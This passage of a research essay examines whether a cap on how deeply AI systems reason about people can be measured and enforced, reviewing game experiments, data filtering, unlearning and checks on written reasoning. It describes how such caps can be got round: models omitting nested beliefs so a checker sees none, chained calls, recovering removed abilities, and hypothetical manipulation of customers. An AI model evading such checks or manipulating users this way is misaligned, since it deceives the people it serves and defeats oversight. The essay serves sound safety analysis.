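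Low scores are also hard to interpret because the simulated opponents were noisy, meaning they sometimes departed from their usual choice. Zhang and Sarkar counted only the best response to the usual choice as correct. The table uses the least noisy of three settings, but even there the answer counted as correct often didn't earn the most. By their formula, a depth-1 opponent in the demand game asks for 19 only about 41 per cent of the time and nearly always asks for less the rest of the time. Against such an opponent, the demand counted as correct, 18, earns 5.9 on average, while a demand of 15 earns 10.5.

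Some of the models' apparent failures were probably good decisions. In the auction against a depth-1 opponent, the bid counted as correct is 2, but the most profitable bid is 3. The models' bids in that game were within one step of the target 77.5 to 89.5 per cent of the time. In the request game against a depth-9 opponent, the models identified the opponent almost perfectly, but in 64 of 80 games they chose 70 instead of 50, the choice counted as correct. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back on the level-0 choice. But 70 earns 70 for certain, while 50 earns about 68 on average, because this opponent makes its usual choice, 52, only about 76 per cent of the time.

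Zhang and Sarkar also compared the models' written reasoning with their actions. They had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and copy out the choice that the model expected its opponent to make. With the level stated, the depth implied by this expectation matched the depth of the action almost perfectly from 1 to 10. The true match is probably somewhat weaker, because confused answers were harder to classify and often dropped out of the comparison. The match also doesn't prove that the written reasoning produced the action, since a model can settle on an answer before writing the justification.

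### Deeper than people in one game, shallower in another

Zhang and Sarkar did not compare their models with people. Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, compared six older models with people from published experiments. They asked each model for 100 answers per game, without saying how deeply the other players reasoned, and estimated the average number of steps in a cognitive hierarchy:

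| | Guessing game, two thirds | Guessing game, four thirds | Two-person guessing games | 11–20 game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.00 | – | 0.91 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 4.42 | 0.95 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | – | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 0.00 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
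| People | 0.00 | 0.36 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash have no score in the two-person games because they couldn't work out a best response even when given the other player's guess.

The model o1-preview reasoned more deeply than people in both kinds of guessing game and less deeply in the 11–20 game. The fraction used in the guessing game mattered just as much as the type of game. Each step of reasoning multiplies the guess by that fraction, so two thirds lowers the guess and four thirds raises it, from 50 to 66.7 and then 88.9. Although the logic is the same, most of the models' estimated depths fell to zero with four thirds. Kader and Lee suspect that the models' training data mostly covered versions in which the numbers go down.

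These estimates are too uncertain for a regulator to base a cap on. The average of 0.00 for people in the standard guessing game is hard to reconcile with the clusters Nagel found at depths 1 and 2, and its 95 per cent confidence interval reaches 1.09. The interval for Claude Sonnet 4 in the same game runs from 0.00 to 4.23.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, found that estimated reasoning depth varied even more across 13 games. They tested 22 models, including GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3 Opus and several versions of Llama 3.1. They estimated o1's depth at 4.74 in a game of pure conflict and 0.14 in one like the prisoner's dilemma. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.08 in the game of pure conflict and 4.23 in one that rewards cooperation.

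Some of these low scores may reflect the models' goals rather than shallow reasoning. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting always gives a player a higher payoff, so players at every depth from 1 upwards defect. A model that cooperates therefore looks like a level-0 player, though it may have reasoned carefully and aimed for the outcome that is better for both players. Estimates of depth assume that the model tries to maximise its own payoff, but developers train assistants to pursue other goals.

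Telling models to reason step by step had no consistent effect. It raised Claude 3 Opus from 1.13 to 4.26 in the game of pure conflict and lowered GPT-4o from 1.54 to 0.51. Jia and colleagues compared models with people in only one game, where 17 of the set-ups they tried did better than people.

Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) report in their preface to *ToM4AI 2026* that the psychologist Geoff Bird called for researchers to abandon inadequate tests at a workshop in January 2026. Bird said that the core of theory of mind is how well it carries over from one context to another. By that standard, none of the models that Kader and Lee or Jia and colleagues tested showed a stable depth of reasoning. Neither did the Ohio students whom Georganas and colleagues tested, so the inconsistency may come partly from the games.

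### How far models go when nobody tells them

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, measured both how deeply models can reason about an opponent and how deeply they do so when not told to. They tested eight models in the two-thirds guessing game, the 11–20 game and a new game with six actions per player and no story. When the prompt specified how deeply the opponent reasoned, most models could find the best response even to fairly deep reasoning. Their failures in the guessing game were mainly arithmetic errors.

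When the models could choose how deeply to reason in the guessing game, most stopped at depth 3 or 4. Some reasoned further, then gave a shallower answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking wrote more steps than its final answer needed in 37 per cent of its runs, and o3 did so in 21 per cent. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli suggest that these models adjusted their answers to what they had learned about how people behave, rather than treating the game as pure logic.

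The researchers then changed only the description of the opponent. The table shows the most common depth for each description. "No limit" means the model went straight to the equilibrium.

| Model | No description | "Human" | Language model | Itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2 | 2 | No limit | No limit |
| OpenAI o3-mini | No limit | 2 | No limit | No limit |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 3 | 2 | 4 | No limit |
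| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 3 | 4 | No limit |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | No limit |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No limit | 4 | No limit | No limit |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3 | 3 | No limit | No limit |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | No limit | 2 | No limit | No limit |

Five of the eight models used two steps of reasoning against a "human", as if they expected people to use only one. This is good play in a guessing game, but it is also the gap that a relative cap should prevent, and the models showed it without being told to outwit people.

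For most of the models, replacing "human" with "language model" in the prompt removed the limit. The depth a model shows without guidance therefore depends on how the prompt describes its opponent, so anyone who writes the prompt can change it.

In a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) argues instead that a model's depth of reasoning depends on its size and the type of game, and doesn't change during play. His evidence comes from six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

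In the guessing game, larger models mostly guessed lower, which suggests more steps of reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter model was an exception, guessing 44.4 every time. Counted from 50, that is less than one step. But 44.4 is also 100 × (2/3)², so the model may have taken two full steps from 100. Checking this model against a cap of 1 would require knowing whether it started from 50 or 100.

Teo's evidence for fixed levels comes mainly from a ten-round game in which four players decide how much of their money to put into a shared pot. People typically give about half at first, then reduce their contributions by an average of 0.91 tokens a round in the data he used. Models of every size, on average, gave slightly more as the game went on. Even when the prompt announced the last round, the largest model hardly ever held back its money, though it could no longer gain by encouraging the others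 to give.

This is fair evidence about small Qwen 2.5 models, which are now well out of date, but not about language models in general. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark in which more capable models did stop cooperating in the last round. Kader and Lee also found that models adjusted over ten rounds of the guessing game, and all but Gemini 1.5 Flash came close to the equilibrium by the end.

### Reasoning about others or following a trend

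Improvement over several rounds can look like deeper reasoning. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) had six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, play each other in 15 small games of 30 rounds each. The models' average depth was between 0.66 and 1.13. When they could see all the previous rounds, every average rose, and DeepSeek-V3's went from 0.66 to 1.46. Discussing the game with an adviser, a second model of the same type, lowered the average for five of the six.

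A player who sees a record of past rounds can use it to reason about what the others are thinking, or can simply continue a pattern. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, using GPT-5 and Qwen3-Plus, both since superseded. Fifty agents running on the same model decide each round whether to join a public project at an announced price. Joining becomes more valuable as more agents join. In equilibrium, the number who join depends only on the current price, so a perfectly rational group would have no use for the history.

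The researchers presented the same six prices in different orders. The table covers the version where the agents depended less on one another. It shows how far GPT-5's average error fell when the agents could see the last three rounds. The error is the gap between the actual and the equilibrium number of participants.

| Order of prices | Error without history | Error with three rounds of history |
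|---|---|---|
| Rising | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Falling | 9.0 | 2.1 |
| Jumping, with narrowing swings | 15.9 | 7.3 |
| Jumping, with widening swings | 17.2 | 3.3 |

The researchers conclude that history helps mainly when there is a trend to follow, and that the models are therefore extrapolating. The first three rows fit this fairly well. With stronger dependence between agents, history cut the error by half when prices rose but only by a quarter when they jumped with narrowing swings. The last row doesn't fit, because the error fell by about 14 participants without a steady trend.

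In the first column, the agents had no history and couldn't know the order of the prices, so the order shouldn't have mattered. Yet the error ranged from 6.2 to 17.2, and the experiment doesn't explain why. Also, if the other 49 agents aren't in equilibrium, their past choices help to predict their next ones, so paying attention to history isn't a sign of poor reasoning. The experiment shows that GPT-5 did not play like a perfectly rational agent, but it is only weak evidence that GPT-5 wasn't reasoning about the others.

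If the models were extrapolating, they were reasoning at depth 1 at most, however well they performed. A test that scores only their results could then greatly overestimate their depth.

### Looking for beliefs inside a model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity with a probe, a small program trained to predict a particular fact from that activity. If a probe can predict what a character in a story wrongly believes, the model's activity must contain that information in some form. Wentao Zhu and colleagues reported that probes could do this in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024). They also found that altering the activity the probes identified changed the models' performance on theory-of-mind questions.

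This is decent evidence that some models represent what others believe about the world, but it doesn't establish how deeply those models reason about others. A model at depth 1 could represent a customer's belief that a phone has a long battery life and use it to predict what the customer will buy. Depth 2 requires representing what the customer expects the model to do.

In Ring 11–20, a model that picks 11 at depth 3 expects its neighbours to pick 14, because it thinks they expect others to pick 17. A probe should be able to find both the 14 and the 17 in the model's activity. If researchers changed the 17 there to a 20, the model should expect its neighbours to pick 17, and so pick 14 itself. If it still picked 11, it had probably found the answer another way, perhaps by recalling a list.

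Probes may detect information that the model never uses or miss information stored in a form they can't read. They also need training examples with known answers. These are easy to produce for a game with fixed rules, but nobody can label every layer of belief in a conversation about a pension.

### Which depth a cap has to limit

The studies mostly measure either how deeply a model can reason when told to or how deeply it reasons by default. When told to, current models can reach depth 9 or 10, while older ones often stopped at 3 or 4 by default. A cap would limit a different quantity, how deeply the system reasons about the person it is dealing with.

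Hardly anyone has measured how deeply a language model reasons about a real person. The closest evidence is the "human" column from Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli, but the human there was only a word in the prompt. A model talking to a real person has that person's own words, and perhaps months of earlier conversations. It may reason more deeply because it has more information, or less deeply because it can predict the person from experience.

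A developer would also need to know the maximum depth, not just the typical one. A sales assistant that normally takes two steps but takes four when a large order is at stake would break a cap of 2 when it mattered most. A test showing that a model can't reason past the cap would settle the question, but the models that Zhang and Sarkar tested would all fail it at any cap up to depth 8. The developer would then have only evidence of how deeply the model tends to reason, and changing one or two words in the prompt can alter that depth.

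Better games would not remove every source of error. Zhang and Sarkar cite work in which models did much worse when researchers replaced well-known games with randomly generated ones, so some of the models' apparent depth of reasoning may come from memory. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently than it would with a customer. And some reasoning never appears in writing. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli found that the length of a model's answer did not predict its accuracy, and they cite evidence that larger models plan several steps ahead before they produce their first word.

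Researchers could have models play Ring 11–20 against real people instead of opponents that are only described as "human". Applying the result to ordinary conversation would still be difficult, because a conversation has no fixed list of moves and no agreed payoffs. Suppose an assistant recommends the cheaper of two phones. The same sentence could come from reasoning at different depths. The assistant may be repeating the most common advice (depth 0), or it may have predicted that the customer will buy that phone (depth 1). It may also expect the customer to suspect a sales pitch, and be recommending the cheap phone to win enough trust to sell them an expensive insurance policy (depth 3).

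## Ways to enforce a cap and where each gives out

Capping depth is easy if the system's code already stores the depth as a number. In a planner based on the interactive POMDP, the rule a(k) = BR(a(k−1)) becomes a function that calls itself. To find a reply at depth 3, it works out the other party's reply at depth 2, which requires a reply at depth 1, and so on down to the anchor. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call the number that controls this the strategy level. Once an engineer has fixed it, the agent can't reason any deeper, however long it runs and however much is at stake.

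*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) describes a simpler planner with the same property, for situations where everyone can see the state of the world. It computes each level's policy from the policies of all lower levels, which it weights equally if the designers know nothing about the other party. An inspector could check the limit in either program by reading the code.

Such planners can't follow a conversation, so Shi, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *MuMA-ToM*, combined one with language models. Their system answers questions about pairs of people in a simulated home. In one scene, Sarah moves a book that David has just put on his desk. Whether she is helping or hindering him depends on where she thinks he wants it. The designers limited the nesting to two levels. The first covers the state of the world, and the second covers the other person's goals and beliefs about that state. The system still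 did better than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the 900 questions, though people got nearly all of them right. But language models also do part of the planning, and the two-level limit doesn't restrict how deeply they reason when they judge what Sarah would probably do.

### Leaving the material out of training

A language model has no built-in setting for how deeply it models people. The most thorough way to impose a cap is never to teach the model the unwanted ability. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They searched the training text for documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist, then either removed those documents or passed them to a second filter. The resulting models, with 6.9 billion parameters, withstood up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of further training on the removed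 subject, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as the test subject. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. It scored about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions.

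These impressive results are about facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, and note that it hasn't worked reliably against tendencies such as toxicity. Reasoning about other people appears in all kinds of text, from novels to office emails. A filter for a cap of 2 would have to keep "he knows she expects a lie" and remove "she knows that he knows she expects a lie". It would also have to catch nearly every instance, because a model can learn from the few that remain. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from snippets quoted in English documents.

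Even a perfect filter might not work, because the third step repeats the same operation as the second. A model that can take two steps may not need to learn anything new to take a third, whereas a model can't easily work out the symptoms of a disease it has never read about. Users could also supply the information that was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt.

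### Removing the ability afterwards

Unlearning is the removal of an ability from a trained model. One common method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), trains the model further so that text on the unwanted subject produces meaningless internal activity, while affecting other subjects as little as possible.

An ability removed by unlearning often comes back. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning, concludes that one family of methods often suppresses knowledge without erasing it, and that training on related but harmless text can restore it. A firm that trained a capped assistant on its own sales chats might undo the cap by accident. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) therefore judges removal by comparison with a model that never learned the ability.

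Conversation alone can sometimes bring back knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) reports that many unlearning methods failed once the researchers added earlier dialogue or corrections to a question. Stronger unlearning held up better but made the models' answers worse. The researchers tested only two fairly small models on multiple-choice questions, but the finding is relevant because a cap on an assistant would have to hold in dialogue.

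In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to impair theory of mind in language models. They looked for the parameters that matter most when a model answers questions about other people's beliefs. In a typical question, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to say what Sam thinks is in it. Of these parameters, they spared those that also matter for ordinary text and replaced the rest with an average value. In Llama 3 8B, changing at most 0.003 per cent of the parameters in each weight matrix cut the average score from 61.7 to 49.0 per cent.

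Most of the models also did worse outside theory of mind, on a general knowledge test and at repeating a passage of text. In the version of Llama 3 8B trained to follow instructions, the average theory-of-mind score fell from 60.8 to 51.7 per cent, but the score for false beliefs like Sam's rose from 87.5 to 96 per cent. The losses included questions where the character could see what was inside the container or had been told. The change may therefore have weakened the model's ability to follow the story rather than its understanding of beliefs. In Jamba 1.5 Mini, which has a different design, the average score rose slightly.

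A more precise method might still remove something useful. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) switched off the units in 20 models that responded most distinctively to questions about mental states, at most 1 per cent of the total. The models became worse at theory of mind and at understanding implied meaning, and both abilities declined more than when the researchers switched off the same number of units that hardly responded to such questions. The models also became worse at keeping track of objects, so the targeted units probably do more than social reasoning.

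Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence suggestive. If they are right, removing theory of mind would also make a model worse at picking up implied meanings, such as "not all" in "some of the students passed". A cap would have to remove the third layer of belief and leave the first two intact, which neither study attempted.

### Training against deep reasoning

Developers could also penalise a model whenever it reasons too deeply. In Ring 11–20, they could reward the depth-2 answer, 14, and penalise the depth-3 answer, 11. But the model might learn to work out 11 and then say 14. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, which found that further training usually adds only a "wrapper" over abilities that remain in the model.

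Training against an ability works better if it starts early. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from the training text of small language models. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of those documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then trained each model on medical papers and measured how much text it needed to catch up with a model trained on unfiltered text. The table shows the results for models with about a billion parameters. The last column measures damage to a neighbouring subject, as the increase in how improbable the correct answers are under the model.

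| Method | Medical text needed to catch up (million tokens) | Damage to biology |
|---|---|---|
| Removing medical documents | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Removing documents, then RMU | 0.15 | 1.13 |
| Removing medical tokens | 0.23 | 1.01 |
| Removing documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 | 0.59 |

Undoing the suppression took 20 times as much text as undoing document filtering alone. The ratio was only three in the smallest models, so the method may work even better in larger ones. After the suppressed models had caught up at predicting medical text, they were still worse at answering medical questions.

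But 2.09 million tokens is roughly the length of 15 to 20 novels, and only about 0.01 per cent of the model's original training text. O'Brien and colleagues think the cost of collecting specialist text might deter attackers, but someone who wanted to restore nested reasoning about people could probably use novels instead.

### Checking written reasoning and limiting computation

If a model writes out its reasoning before it acts, a second program can check it for nested beliefs and block the action. This is simplest in games. In the request game that Zhang and Sarkar used, a model may write 70 for a level-0 opponent, 68 for level 1 and 66 for level 2. A checker can count these numbers, much as Zhang and Sarkar did with the help of another language model.

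Models often don't spell out nested beliefs in their written reasoning. When the models had to infer an opponent's level from past play, Zhang and Sarkar recorded how often the models wrote that the opponent was thinking about the model's choice. DeepSeek v4 Pro did so in 66 per cent of games and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 6 per cent. A checker that searched for such statements would have found nothing in the other 94 per cent of Sonnet's games, yet in 19 per cent of those Sonnet chose the action for the target depth. It may have done so without nested reasoning, since one step is enough to answer a predictable opponent, but the checker couldn't have distinguished this from nested reasoning left unwritten. If developers penalised models for writing down nested beliefs, the models could also learn to leave them out.

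A limit on computation, such as a maximum length for the reasoning, doesn't depend on what the model writes. But it controls depth poorly because an extra step can take very little computation. In the guessing game, a step is one multiplication by two thirds. A limit that lets an assistant check a drug dose or debug a program also leaves room for ten steps of reasoning about the user. Jia and colleagues also found that more reasoning doesn't reliably mean deeper reasoning.

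### Ways round a limit

Even if developers could limit recursion, a system might reach the same answers without it. In the two-thirds guessing game, a program can ask which number x would still be right if everybody chose it. The equation x = 2x/3 has only one solution, 0, which is also the answer of a player with unlimited depth. The program needs no view about what anyone thinks. Zhang and Sarkar criticise many existing tests because a model can find the right action in this way. (Their Ring 11–20 blocks the simplest version of the shortcut, because no number in it is the best response to itself.)

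This shortcut matters more for measuring a cap than for protecting people, because playing the equilibrium is often a poor response to how real people play, and so a poor way to exploit them.

Chaining calls is a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues' K-level prompting method makes a new call to the language model for each level. Suppose each player in the guessing game aims for 0.8 times the average. The first call includes no prediction of the other players' choices and might return 50. The second call receives 50 as the prediction and returns 40. The third receives 40 and returns 32, the depth-2 answer. No call takes more than one step, so a limit of one step per call would not stop the system from reaching depth 2. In practice, GPT-4's average first guess with three levels of calls was 32.8.

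Limiting the number of calls would not help much in a conversation between two people. The recipe simulates each player's view of every other player, so following it literally for three levels takes 21 calls in a group of five but only three with two players. A user could do it by hand, by asking one chatbot how a customer will read an offer, then pasting the answer into another chatbot and asking for the best reply.

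Another problem with a relative cap is that setting it requires modelling the user. Suppose a shopper turns down an assistant's first offer. They may find the price too high, or they may expect a refusal to bring a better offer. To tell which, the assistant has to consider what the shopper expects of it, which is the kind of reasoning the cap is meant to restrict.

The estimate would also be unreliable. When Zhang and Sarkar's models had to infer an opponent's level from its past choices, they did worse at the two noisier settings. By the researchers' formula, a depth-1 opponent in the request game makes its usual choice only about 30 per cent of the time at one of these settings and 10 per cent at the other. Zhang and colleagues also say it is difficult to identify how deeply an opponent is thinking. If the estimates were accurate, they would identify the users who are easiest to fool.

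Training a system without any human text would not keep it entirely ignorant of people. *Thoughts on Human Models* points out that even puzzles reveal something about whoever set them. For example, the sequence 2, 4, 8 could continue with 16, or with 14 if the gaps grow by two each time. A program that learns to answer 16 has learned something about what puzzle-setters usually have in mind. That is far from knowing how to manipulate them, so this is a minor objection to a depth cap, but a bigger one to any plan that relies on complete ignorance of people.

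### Where a cap could work

One way to address the chaining problem is to limit the whole system instead of each call. The software could label every prediction with its depth. A call that used a depth-1 prediction would produce a depth-2 answer, and the software would block any call that exceeded the cap. In the guessing game example, a cap of 1 would block the third call.

This works for planners because their labels are accurate. A language model, however, may take three steps within a call labelled as one, and the labels disappear when a user copies text from one service to another. The system would also need a reliable way to tell whenever it is modelling a human, as Arbital required of the behaviourist genie.

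Testing the model alone would not show whether the cap holds. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, conclude from a survey that such tests can't establish that an ability is gone from a system with memory, search, tools and other agents. They recommend tracking how these parts depend on one another and testing whether the ability returns. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of their defences withstood an attack that combined further training with information in the prompt. Moving the cap to the whole system therefore doesn't solve the problem for language models.

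The more successful reply is to use caps only for narrow tasks such as bidding, where the possible actions are few and known in advance. In Zhang and Sarkar's auction, a player at depth 0 bids 0 and each further step adds 1 to the bid. A separate program could enforce a cap of 2 by rejecting any bid above 2. The program would block a bid of 5 whether the system reached it by recursion, by solving an equation, by chaining calls or by learning from past payoffs. It would limit what the system could bid, but not how deeply the system could reason.

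An auditor could also test the bidding system using the idea behind Kneeland's ring games. The auditor would change a payoff that affects a bidder's choice only at depth 3 or more, then run the system again. If the system has a cap of 2, its bid should stay the same. A system that solves for the equilibrium would usually change its bid and fail the test. A system that had only learned which bids are profitable would pass, so the auditor would still need the program that rejects bids.

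Both checks require the auditor to know the payoffs. A high bid may come from deep reasoning or from a buyer who badly wants the item, so bidders would have to disclose how much they value it. Each depth must also lead to a different action in the game, which is not the case in the division of books and hats. A firm whose system can't bid above 2 will lose to rivals without a cap, so the auction house would have to impose the same rule on every automated bidder.

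Negotiation could work in the same way if the system only exchanges offers from a fixed list and uses fixed wording. A system that can write freely can falsely claim that another buyer is waiting, which takes only one step of reasoning.
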